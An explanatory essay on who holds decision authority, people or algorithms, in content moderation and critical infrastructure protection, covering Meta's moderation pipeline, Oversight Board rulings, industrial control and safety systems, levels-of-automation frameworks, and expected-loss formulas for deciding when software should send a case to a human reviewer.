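# Who decides, people or algorithms, in content moderation and critical infrastructure protection

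## How content moderation and infrastructure protection make decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts may stay on an online platform. Critical infrastructure protection means keeping power grids, water systems, pipelines, railways and similar services safe and running through both accidents and attacks. Software now makes a large share of the decisions in both fields, often before any person has looked at the case. People write the rules and handle the cases that software cannot settle. Platforms and infrastructure operators design their systems to send different kinds of cases to people.

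Suppose a user reports a post for hate speech. The post shows a racist slogan above a picture, and its author may be attacking a group of people or quoting the slogan to condemn it. Software may decide within seconds whether to remove the post. Otherwise, a paid reviewer decides hours or days later. The platform can restore a removed post, but the conversation it belonged to may be over by then.

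Suppose an alarm sounds in a chemical plant's control room because the pressure reading for a vessel is far too high. The sensor may have failed, or an intruder may have entered the plant's network and tampered with the equipment. An automatic safety system may shut the process down before the operator has finished reading the alarm. If it does not, the operator may have only minutes to decide what to do, and a security team may then have to decide whether to disconnect part of the network. The operator can restart the plant after an unnecessary shutdown but cannot undo an injury.

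### The path of a post

According to *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, algorithms on social media usually sort the material and carry out some steps themselves, while human moderators handle unclear or sensitive cases. Much of the public detail comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation publishes its rulings on individual posts.

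An early check compares a new file with files that people have already judged. Software turns an image into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for a match in a bank of stored hashes. Meta keeps separate banks for separate policies. It can set a bank to delete matches, cover them with a warning screen, or ignore them if the bank holds permitted material. The software can check files as users upload them or search those already on the platform. Companies also share hashes. According to CDT (2022), a digital rights group, Meta takes part in the shared database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body.

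Near-copies are harder. Some systems remove them automatically and others send them to a reviewer for confirmation, according to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for moderation staff. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image of a misleading headline. A screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top should count as the same item, but a version with two small word changes that make the headline true should not, even though all three images look almost alike.

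Posts that match nothing on file go to classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses that estimate to decide whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a reviewer.

The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* ruling follows one post through these stages. In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a piece of shell-work that records a story. Its title was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. The accompanying text said the belt was about the unmarked graves found at a former residential school in Kamloops, Canada. No user reported the post, but two classifiers flagged it the next day. One analysed the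 content and returned low confidence that it broke the rules. The other estimated from contextual signals that the post might spread widely. Because widely shared hate speech can do great harm, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer.

Language models may now also influence moderation decisions. In the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* (2026), Meta explained that it now uses large language models, which can interpret a post's wording more flexibly than older classifiers, to reassess some content already flagged for removal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move towards "AI-first enforcement".

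Meta orders the queue of posts awaiting human review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast each post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, the company routes posts to reviewers by language and subject and escalates difficult cases to specialists. Context matters most at this stage, since the same slur can be an insult from one person and a form of self-empowerment from another. Sometimes the context comes late in the post, as with the Instagram video discussed in the Oversight Board's *Responding to antisemitism*, which opened with the musician Ye praising Hitler and then cut to a television reporter who condemned him. Meta removed the video but restored it after the Board raised the case, because Meta's rules allow people to share hate speech to condemn it.

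The artist's post fell under the same exception, but a reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region judged it to be hate speech and removed it. By then it had more than 4,000 views. Besides removing a post, a platform can record a strike against the account, limit the account's features or disable the account.

The platform should then tell the user what it has done, and the user can appeal. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Moderators at Meta do not record their reasons, so the company could not explain why the same mistake had happened twice. Meta restored the post on 27 August, after the Board had selected the case, but did not tell the artist until 30 September.

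Users in the European Union can also challenge moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Dispute bodies outside the companies have overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms themselves reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in the law's first two years.

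Several of these steps can be final without human review. Software can remove a post because it matches a bank or scores high enough with a classifier, and that removal stands if the user doesn't appeal. Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that most removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically. Software can also end a case by leaving the post up. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image of an Indian public figure as pornography. The report closed automatically after 48 hours without review, and so did the appeal. Meta looked at the case again and took the image down only after the user went to the Oversight Board. Meta does reserve the final decision for people when a user appeals the disabling of an account.

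### The path of an alarm

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes OT's basic unit as a loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target that people have chosen (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker makes the correction.

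In the chemical plant, the pressure sensor sends its reading to a local controller, usually a small industrial computer called a PLC. If the reading is a little high, the controller opens a valve slightly. Such loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Nobody approves the individual corrections, and the fastest loops run too quickly for anyone to do so.

If pressure in an industrial process exceeds a limit that engineers set in advance, a safety instrumented system brings the process to a safe state, for instance by shutting off the feed. The system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and is often independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure there does not disable it too. Some newer plants connect the two, which lets the safety system pass information to the control system. On an electricity network, protective relays do a comparable job, opening a circuit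 breaker when they detect a fault. Most relays have local programming and can act "without direct instructions from the control center", as NIST puts it.

The control-room operator sees all this on a screen, the human-machine interface. In a system spread over many sites, a central server collects readings at regular intervals (5 seconds or 60 seconds in NIST's examples) and checks for urgent alarms in between. The operator can change a set point, stop a unit or send someone to look at the gauge. Some monitoring systems leave the whole response to people. For example, a sensor may show that a server room is too hot, but a person has to turn on the cooling.

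A security team watches the network, rather than the process, for signs of an intruder, such as an unfamiliar login or a command that nobody in the control room sent. The team can isolate a machine or block a connection, but operators may need that connection. In an example from NIST, a disrupted microwave link in a power grid's control system leaves operators without monitoring and control. A large generating unit could then go offline, the grid could lose its balance, and the resulting blackout could spread to refineries and water treatment.

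Engineers often arrange these layers by the Purdue Model, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) also use in their guidance on AI in OT. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, and supervisory systems with operators' screens at level 2. Level 3 covers the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Decisions near the bottom are fast and rest on a few local readings, while those higher up take longer and can draw on much more information.

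The business networks are ordinary office IT, and OT differs from it in ways that affect who can safely decide what. Office IT handles information and can usually tolerate a short interruption. OT acts on the physical world, so human safety comes first, and even a momentary outage may be unacceptable. According to NIST, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Access restrictions, for example, must not keep an operator from the controls in an emergency. An office technician can restart a faulty machine or install an update the same day, but OT owners must test an update thoroughly and often have to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment also typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and older devices may lack basic features such as password protection.

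### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is acting when action was not warranted. A false negative is failing to act when it was.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how software repeated a reviewer's mistake. In 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest, in which three officers beat a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, although Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters such a bank. In January 2022, 16 months after the cartoon was posted, the matching software removed it, along with identical copies elsewhere. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210. The successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The original post was restored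 about a month after its removal. The equivalent in a plant is a safety system that shuts down a healthy process because a broken sensor gives a false pressure reading.

The emoji ruling gives two examples of false negatives. In May 2025, a Facebook user in Brazil and an Instagram user in Ireland used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment. Classifiers identified both but took no action, and human reviewers left them up on appeal. Meta removed them in July, after the Oversight Board selected the cases. Language models played no part in either case, and a second opinion focused on posts flagged for removal would not obviously have helped with posts that were staying up. In a plant, a false negative might come from a sensor stuck at a normal reading while the real pressure climbs, or from an intruder who feeds the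 controller false values. Either way, the protection system does not act because every value it receives is within limits.

Reducing a given system's false positives tends to increase its false negatives, and vice versa. Meta acknowledges that technology set too aggressively would remove millions of permitted posts, and that a less aggressive setting would miss altered copies of banned ones.

### The two domains compared

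The greatest difference is in the volume of decisions. In early September 2026, the European Commission's public database held about 3.8 billion statements of reasons, the notices in which platforms explain their restrictions, for the previous 180 days. They came from 367 platforms, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Maynard found in *DSA statements of reasons* that the large majority of entries concern product listings on Google Shopping, not social media posts. TikTok's figures better show the volume on a single social platform. According to the news site Khusoko, TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about two million a day. Automated detection caught 178 million of them, and TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million.

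Control loops also run in enormous numbers, but they mostly make routine adjustments. Decisions comparable to removing content, such as shutting down a unit or isolating a network, are far rarer, and each matters more.

| | Content moderation | Infrastructure protection |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Millions of decisions a day on the largest platforms | Constant small adjustments; few shutdowns or disconnections |
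| Time available | Seconds at upload; hours or days for review | Milliseconds to minutes for automatic control; often minutes for an operator; longer for a security investigation |
| Reversibility | The platform can restore a post or account, but not the audience or income lost meanwhile | Operators can restart equipment, at a cost; injury and physical damage may be permanent |
| Who is harmed | The author, if removal was wrong; the people a post targets, if it wrongly stays up | Workers, neighbours and everyone who depends on the service |
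| Can the correct answer be known afterwards? | Often only as a judgement, on which reviewers may differ | Often, by inspecting equipment and records, though a disaster that protection prevented leaves less to inspect |
| Does an adversary adapt? | Yes, for example with coded words and emojis | Intruders do; worn-out sensors do not |

These contrasts have exceptions. A threat of violence on a platform can be as urgent as an alarm at a facility, and an operator can have plenty of time to respond to a slow leak.

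Both domains raise three questions. The first is which decisions algorithms should make and which people should make, given how often each errs and how much harm the errors do. The second is whether human oversight works, that is, whether reviewers and operators catch the software's mistakes. The third is why people who agree about the errors and the harm can still disagree about who should decide.

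## What it means to hold decision authority

Decision authority is the recognised power to settle what happens in a case. Several people and programs had a part in the first removal of the wampum belt post, but only the reviewer held that power. The classifiers' flags were advisory. The reviewer decided that the post was hate speech, and software carried out the decision by removing it. Policy staff had written the hate speech rule, with its exception for condemning hatred, before the post existed. Meta as a company had to account to the Oversight Board for the mistaken removal.

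A person can hold one of these roles without the others. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes jobs that automation had made more common, in which operators have a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Such operators are accountable for a process that mostly runs itself. A field technician who closes a valve because the control room told her to carries out someone else's decision and may not be accountable for it.

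The hardest distinction to draw is between advice and decision. If a reviewer never rejects the software's recommendation, the recommendation settles the case in practice. Formal authority is given by a rule, a job description or a computer's permissions, while effective authority is authority that its holder has the time, information, competence and freedom to use. Suppose a plant's manual lets the night operator stop a production line, but her manager has told her never to do so without telephoning him. Her authority is only formal because she isn't free to act on her own, even if she knows exactly what is wrong and has plenty of time.

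### Four points where authority can sit

Someone decides each case, but much of the outcome depends on choices other people made earlier, and someone else may be able to reverse the decision later.

| | A post that may be hate speech | A vessel whose pressure may be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the policy | Policy staff decide that users may quote a slur in order to condemn it | Managers and engineers decide which hazards call for automatic shutdown |
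| Setting the threshold | A team picks the score above which software removes a post without review | An engineer picks the pressure at which the safety system shuts off the feed |
| Deciding the case | Software removes the post, or a reviewer does | The safety system shuts off the feed, or the operator stops the unit first |
| Reviewing the outcome | A second reviewer rules on the user's appeal | Staff inspect the equipment and decide whether to restart |

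The people at these points can unintentionally work against one another. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines this using the example of a public employment service. A "strategic decision-maker", such as a politician or regulator, chooses an algorithm that recommends support for job seekers, to serve a social goal such as lower unemployment. A "practical decision-maker", such as a caseworker, sees each recommendation and makes the final decision. If caseworkers may depart from the recommendations as often as they like, the strategic decision-maker cannot control whether the service meets its goal.

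Limiting the caseworkers to a small share of changes doesn't fully solve the problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the strategic decision-maker can still choose the wrong algorithm by ignoring what the caseworkers will do. Suppose algorithm A would score 90 out of 100 on the service's goals if everyone followed it, and algorithm B would score 88. Caseworkers may change 5% of recommendations. Their changes could lower A's score to 80, because A's benefits depend on a few cases that caseworkers tend to alter, but could lower B's score only to 85. A decision-maker who looks at the algorithms alone would pick A. A more cautious one would compare the worst scores that could result from any changes the caseworkers are allowed to make, and would pick B because its worst score is higher.

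The caseworkers know the labour market but are not experts on the algorithm, and they may not have been told which goals it serves. A caseworker who thinks the aim is to get as many people as possible into work will overrule recommendations meant to help a particular group gain qualifications. She has the formal authority to make the final decision but lacks some of the information she needs to make it well.

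### What people and machines do better

Researchers were trying to divide work between people and machines long before content moderation existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included 11 statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list in full.

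Fitts and his co-authors thought that people were better than the machines of their day at detecting faint light or sound, recognising visual and auditory patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning by fixed rules (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

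Some of Fitts's list is now out of date. A hash bank stores more images than any reviewer could remember, and a classifier learns general patterns from particular examples. The report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list". De Winter and Dodou accept that machines have overtaken people on some of the statements, but argue that the list still captures the main pattern in automation, which is that people hand a task to a machine when the machine does it better. They treat the list as a theory of how people have already divided work, not as a method for designing a new system.

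Even an up-to-date list would cover only ability, which is just one of the reasons for giving a person or an algorithm the power to decide. A platform might find that software judges appeals more consistently than its reviewers do and still want a person to decide them, as Meta does when a user appeals the disabling of an account.

### Levels of automation

A task doesn't have to go wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. Their report is the origin of a widely used scale with ten levels. In its later and better-known wording, the levels are roughly these:

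| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
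| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The scale combines different criteria into a single ranking. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if the person does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person finds out afterwards. A system can also be highly automated in one part of its work and barely automated in another, which a single number cannot show.

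*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses the second problem by grading four kinds of work separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The table below applies this scheme to a moderation system like Meta's and to a protective relay on a power line.

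| | Moderation system | Protective relay |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Mostly automatic: software collects the post and signs of how fast it is spreading, and users add reports | Automatic: the relay measures the electricity on the line |
| Analysing it | Mostly automatic: a classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a rule | Automatic: the relay compares the measurements with its settings |
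| Deciding | Varies: software decides on the highest scores, and a reviewer decides on doubtful posts | Automatic: the relay disconnects the line if the measurements pass the set limit |
| Acting | Automatic: software deletes or restores the post, whoever made the decision | Automatic: the relay makes the circuit breaker open |

The grades show that both systems gather information and act with little human help. They differ in how decisions are made, because the moderation system leaves room for a person mainly at that stage, and only for some posts.

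Some systems change how work is divided between people and computers while they run. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis on such systems, calls the power to order this change invocation authority. It notes that a person or a computer can hold this authority, or each can make suggestions that the other approves. A classifier uses this kind of authority when it hands a doubtful post to a reviewer, as does an operator who switches a pump to manual control.

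The four grades leave out other points at which someone can hold authority. The relay counts as automatic in every row, yet an engineer chose the limit that determines when it disconnects the line. To see the engineer's role, one has to ask how a person's choices affect the outcome as well as how much of the work the machine does.

### In, on and over the loop

People often describe someone's role in an automated system as being "in", "on" or "over" the loop, though writers use these phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two by what would happen if the person did nothing.

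A human is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive because the person's act is part of the decision. In content moderation, for example, the platform removes a post only if a reviewer approves the removal.

A human is on the loop if the system produces a decision by default but the human can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call this role corrective. For example, the system shuts down a plant unless the operator intervenes.

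On the ten-level scale, the line between the two falls between levels 5 and 6. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of an operator's silence, though it looks like a small step towards more automation. If she has left her desk, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

"Over the loop" has no equally settled definition. The most useful meaning is that a person sets the goals, limits and thresholds within which a system decides, but takes no part in individual cases. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call a very similar role "human-in-command". They distinguish it from being in, on or out of the loop, and expect a single infrastructure system to use several of these arrangements at once. In their scheme, software might balance a power grid's load within milliseconds without a person, while a person has to approve the steps that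 restore service after a failure.

Baum and Laux classify the same role as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, since a person who adjusts a limit corrects the system's decisions in advance. They separate it from synchronous correction, in which someone can step in before a decision takes effect, and asynchronous correction, in which someone studies past decisions and changes how the system behaves afterward. Their disagreement with Sharma and Pursiainen is mostly about labels, since in both accounts the person shapes a whole class of decisions but cannot intervene to protect a particular post or plant once the system is running.

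Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. A content reviewer can also have both roles. In the case of the AI-generated image from India, the user's report closed automatically after 48 hours. A reviewer might have been in the loop for removing the image, because it would stay up unless someone acted. But the system could decide to leave it up without a reviewer's input, so for the case as a whole the reviewer was on the loop, with 48 hours to intervene.

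### Approving everything

Suppose a platform removes an account only after an employee clicks "approve", and the employee approves every request within a second or two. By Baum and Laux's definition she is in the loop, because no account is removed without her approval. But she corrects no mistakes, because she approves every request whether or not the software is right.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared and able to watch the system and step in when necessary, and who thereby substantially reduces the risks. An employee who approves everything does not qualify, even if the system cannot run without her approval. Someone who watches a fully automatic system may qualify without ever changing an outcome, because she would have stopped a bad decision if the system had made one.

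Baum and Laux accept that one person can both take part in a decision and check it, but they think combining the roles causes trouble. An employee whose job is to keep requests moving is part of the process she is supposed to check. She is also susceptible to automation bias, an experimentally measured tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Baum and Laux suggest having a separate person look for patterns across many decisions, and designing the approver's screen to show her when her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The distinction between the two roles also matters in law, because some rules require a person to take part in a decision and others require effective oversight of the system.

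### Three hard cases

A moderator who has to follow a detailed rulebook has decision authority only over the questions the rules leave open. If the rulebook bans a certain symbol "unless the post condemns it", someone still has to judge whether a particular post condemns it. Two conscientious moderators could disagree, and the assigned moderator's answer stands unless someone reverses it. She has decision authority over that question, though not over whether the exception should exist. If the rulebook instead requires her to remove every copy of a particular file, she is only carrying out a decision made by the policy staff.

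A rulebook that detailed also weakens the case for employing a moderator at all. De Winter and Dodou discuss an old objection to Fitts's list, which the psychologist James Reason expressed as a paradox in which a machine should do any task that people can describe exactly, and only human flexibility will do for the rest. By that reasoning, a platform that keeps making its rules more exact so that its reviewers will agree may be turning their work into something that software can do. De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts and his co-authors had always included abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as judgement. Moderators are useful for the same reason, as long as the rules leave room for their judgement.

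The second case is an operator who has two seconds to veto an automatic shutdown. She is formally on the loop, but she can hardly read the alarm in that time, let alone check another gauge. Automatic emergency braking leaves no time to intervene, and Baum and Laux say the driver can't meaningfully correct it in the moment. Two seconds is slightly better. If a colleague has just told the operator that he is about to disconnect the pressure sensor, she will know at once that the alarm is false and have time to press a button. The 1951 report edited by Fitts made a similar point about air traffic controllers, who could not decide intelligently in an emergency unless they already understood the current and recent traffic. So the veto gives the operator effective authority over the few false alarms that she can recognise in advance. In nearly every other case, the people who chose the two-second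 limit and the automatic shutdown have already decided the outcome.

In the third case, an engineer sets a threshold once and so decides what happens to a million posts. Suppose a classifier scores a million posts a day and 5,000 of them score between 0.90 and 0.95. If the engineer lowers the threshold for automatic removal from 0.95 to 0.90, the platform removes 5,000 more posts every day. She has read none of them and cannot make an exception for one she would have wanted to keep. She still has authority over the group as a whole, and the software applies her choice to each post. It would be odd to say that she only advised on the removals or carried them out.

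The engineer is also on the loop if she can look at a sample of the 5,000 removals each week and move the threshold. Baum and Laux count a limit as corrective only if people can revise it in light of how the system behaves. A threshold that nobody can revisit is part of the design. The Colombian police cartoon falls between these two cases. The reviewer who mistakenly added it to the image bank determined how the system would treat every later copy. Meta could have reversed that decision at any time, but despite the successful appeals, it did not do so until the Oversight Board took up the case.

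### Does it make sense to divide the work at all?

Critics of Fitts's list say it rests on the assumption that a designer can substitute a machine for a person in one task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make this objection to every method of that kind. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They argue that automation transforms people's work and forces them to change their skills and routines, so asking "who does what" misses the most important effects. They say designers should instead ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

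Suppose a platform's moderation software starts removing all the obvious hate speech, leaving only the doubtful posts to human reviewers. The reviewers now have fewer posts, but every case is hard, they rarely see a clear violation to compare it with, and a target for posts reviewed per hour that used to be reasonable may now be far too high. Moving part of the work to software has also changed the work left to people, perhaps in ways that make them worse at it.

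According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the field that Fitts helped to found tried from the start to make people more reliable, like the machines beside them, through training, design and automation. De Winter and Dodou think that critics have been unfair to the 1951 report, which foresaw several of the problems these critics raise. For example, it warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues also start from the idea that automation changes human activity. They tell designers to judge each level of automation by its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and by its reliability and the harm a wrong decision could do.

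That answers part of the objection, but only if designers can predict those effects, which there is reason to doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss another researcher's suggestion, Kaber's, that models of this kind may fail to predict how real operators behave in complex systems. They welcome his proposal to add teamwork and trust to the models. A high grade for "deciding" describes the machine, so it would be a mistake to infer the operator's performance from it.

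The best defence of the levels is more modest. De Winter and Dodou point out that theories of human-machine teamwork are useful but don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function, which the designer must eventually decide. Good teamwork also doesn't settle what happens when the operator and the software disagree, or when the operator is absent. Suppose the software is about to stop an overheating pump while the operator is away checking a leak. The pump keeps running if the system needs her approval, but stops if she only has a veto. Comparing the levels shows this difference before anyone builds the system, though it can't show how well she will use either power.

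## When an algorithm should be allowed to decide alone

An algorithm should decide a case alone when asking a person would be worse than accepting the algorithm's mistakes. A few estimated quantities are enough to calculate which cases meet this condition. All the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### The cost of each choice

Let p be the probability that action is warranted, for example that a post breaks the rules or that an alarm reflects a real attack. Let a be the loss from acting when action is not warranted (a false positive) and b the loss from not acting when it is (a false negative). If the software acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is (1 − p)a. If it does nothing, its expected loss is pb.

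Human review introduces three more quantities. Each review costs r for the reviewer's time, and the reviewer decides wrongly with probability e. If action was warranted, the harm continues while the case waits, which adds a loss of d.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p)a |
| Do nothing | pb |
| Ask a person | r + e[(1 − p)a + pb] + pd |

The best choice has the lowest expected loss. If nobody is available to review, the software should act whenever p, the probability that the threat is real, is above a/(a + b), where a is the loss from acting unnecessarily and b is the loss from missing a real threat. When the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 0.5. If missing a dangerous rise in pressure at a plant is nine times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, the threshold is 0.1, and its operators should accept a lot of false alarms.

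A reviewer helps most in the middle of the range, where the software is least sure. The review band is the range of p in which asking a person has the lowest expected loss. Setting the expected losses equal gives its two limits:

- Lower limit: (r + ea) / [(1 − e)b + ea − d]
- Upper limit: [(1 − e)a − r] / [(1 − e)a + eb + d]

The software takes no action below the lower limit and acts alone above the upper limit. Review is never the best choice if the lower limit is higher than the upper one, or if d is at least (1 − e)b.

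The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer comes from research on reading printed characters. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) dealt with characters distorted by poor printing or noise in the reading device. Chow assigned a loss to each possible outcome, including an error and a refusal to answer, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution and describes a simple case in which all errors have the same loss, refusals have a smaller loss, and correct answers have none. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.15 for a refusal, the machine should answer only when it is at least 85% sure. Setting the threshold this way is now known as Chow's rule. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the general relation between how often such a system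 errs and how often it refuses.

Chow's rule uses a single penalty when an algorithm declines to decide. The formula for asking a person splits that penalty into the cost of review, the reviewer's mistakes and the harm from delay, each of which can change separately.

### A post that may break the rules

Suppose a platform thinks that wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, so a = b = 1. Reviewing a post is a twentieth as bad as making a mistake (r = 0.05), reviewers are wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1), and a short delay does no harm (d = 0).

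If a classifier gives a post a 0.4 probability of breaking the rules, removing it has an expected loss of 0.6 and leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.4. Sending it to a reviewer has an expected loss of 0.15, so the post should go to a reviewer. In this example, the expected loss from review is the same at any probability because the reviewer's two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Posts with a probability between 0.15 and 0.85 should therefore go to a reviewer.

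If a post has a 0.95 probability of breaking the rules, removing it automatically has an expected loss of 0.05. Review would triple that loss. Even a reviewer who worked for nothing would double it, because she is wrong on one post in ten and the software is wrong on one in twenty posts like this one. An extra human check makes decisions worse wherever the person with the final word errs more often than the software would have.

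If reviewers are wrong three times in ten, the band narrows to between 0.35 and 0.65. The band vanishes once r + e reaches 0.5, because software that picks the likelier answer never has an expected loss above 0.5.

The band also moves when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a post may be a threat of violence, and leaving up a real threat is four times as bad as removing a harmless post (b = 4). With the other numbers unchanged, the band runs from about 0.04 to 0.65. Reviewers should then see some posts that are very probably harmless, and the software should remove posts on its own at a much lower level of confidence than before.

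### How many reviewers the band needs

Suppose the platform receives 10 million posts a day and 3% of them, or 300,000, fall in the review band. If one person can review 400 posts a day, which allows 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift, the platform needs 750 reviewers at work every day, or 1,050 on the payroll if each works five days a week.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook in spring 2023. If each reviewer checked 400 posts a day, together they could review 0.3% of the posts.

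A platform with too few reviewers has to narrow the band. Suppose ours has only 375, and that posts are spread evenly across the band. It can review half of those posts, so it should keep the most doubtful half, from 0.325 to 0.675. A post just outside the new limits would still have been worth reviewing. Leaving it to the software carries a loss of 0.325, compared with 0.15 for a review, so one more place in the queue is worth 0.175. Besides the version with weights, Chow's 1957 paper offers one for a fixed budget of this kind, which fixes the share of refusals and minimises the remaining errors.

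Fixed limits still cause trouble because the numbers of posts and reviewers change. On the evening of an election, the band might hold three times as many posts as usual, so each post waits longer and d rises for all of them. On a quiet night, reviewers sit idle when they could be catching the software's mistakes on posts just outside the band.

Lykouris and Weng propose a method that takes the review queue into account. For each new post, the software estimates the loss from deciding alone over the time that people will still be viewing it. It also uses the number of similar posts already waiting to estimate how much reviewing this one would delay others. It sends the post to a reviewer only if the first estimate, suitably weighted, is larger. Lykouris and Weng prove that the method's average extra loss, compared with an idealised benchmark that has the same review staff, grows roughly with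 the square root of a post's lifetime. For a system that has no reviewers, or relies wholly on them, the extra loss can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. In their simulations, the method did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. However, they assume that a reviewer always discovers the true harm of a post, which amounts to setting e at zero.

They also object to choosing posts for review by their average expected harm. Suppose that, if left up, half the posts of one type do the platform's users 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. Posts of a second type are split the same way, but do 10 units of harm or good. Both types average zero, so a rule based on the average would treat them alike. But perfect review saves an average of 0.5 units per post on the first type and 5 on the second, so a busy reviewer should choose the second type.

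### A server that an intruder may control

Delay matters far more in network defence. Suppose monitoring software at a water company flags a server on the business network and estimates a 0.4 probability of an attack. Isolating a healthy server causes a loss of 50, because staff cannot work until someone reconnects it. Leaving a real intruder alone causes a loss of 100. An analyst on duty is wrong one time in ten, her time is already paid for (r = 0), and waiting for her answer causes a loss of 15 if the attack is real.

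Isolating the server at once has an expected loss of 0.6 × 50 = 30. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. Asking the analyst has an expected loss of 0.1 × (30 + 40) + 0.4 × 15 = 13, so the software should ask. It should also ask for any other value of p between about 0.06 and 0.64. This is reassuring, because nobody could be very confident that p is 0.4 rather than 0.3.

But suppose the attacker will finish before the analyst answers. If the attack is real, the company now loses the full 100 whatever she decides, which adds 40 to the expected loss. If it isn't real, she may still isolate a healthy server by mistake, which adds another 3. Asking her therefore has an expected loss of 43, which is worse than doing nothing, and automatic isolation is the best of the three choices. The analyst is as skilled as before, but her skill can no longer reduce the loss from a real attack.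 With these numbers, automatic isolation becomes better than asking her when the loss from delay reaches 57.5. How often real intrusions move that fast is a factual question about attackers, and the answer is an input to the formula.

The answer can reverse again depending on what isolation would disrupt. Suppose the suspect server feeds the control-room screens, so isolating it would leave operators unable to monitor a running process. A mistaken isolation might then cost 400.

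| | Isolate at once | Do nothing | Ask the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business server, analyst answers in time | 30 | 40 | 13 |
| Business server, attacker finishes first | 30 | 40 | 43 |
| Control-room server, analyst answers in time | 240 | 40 | 34 |

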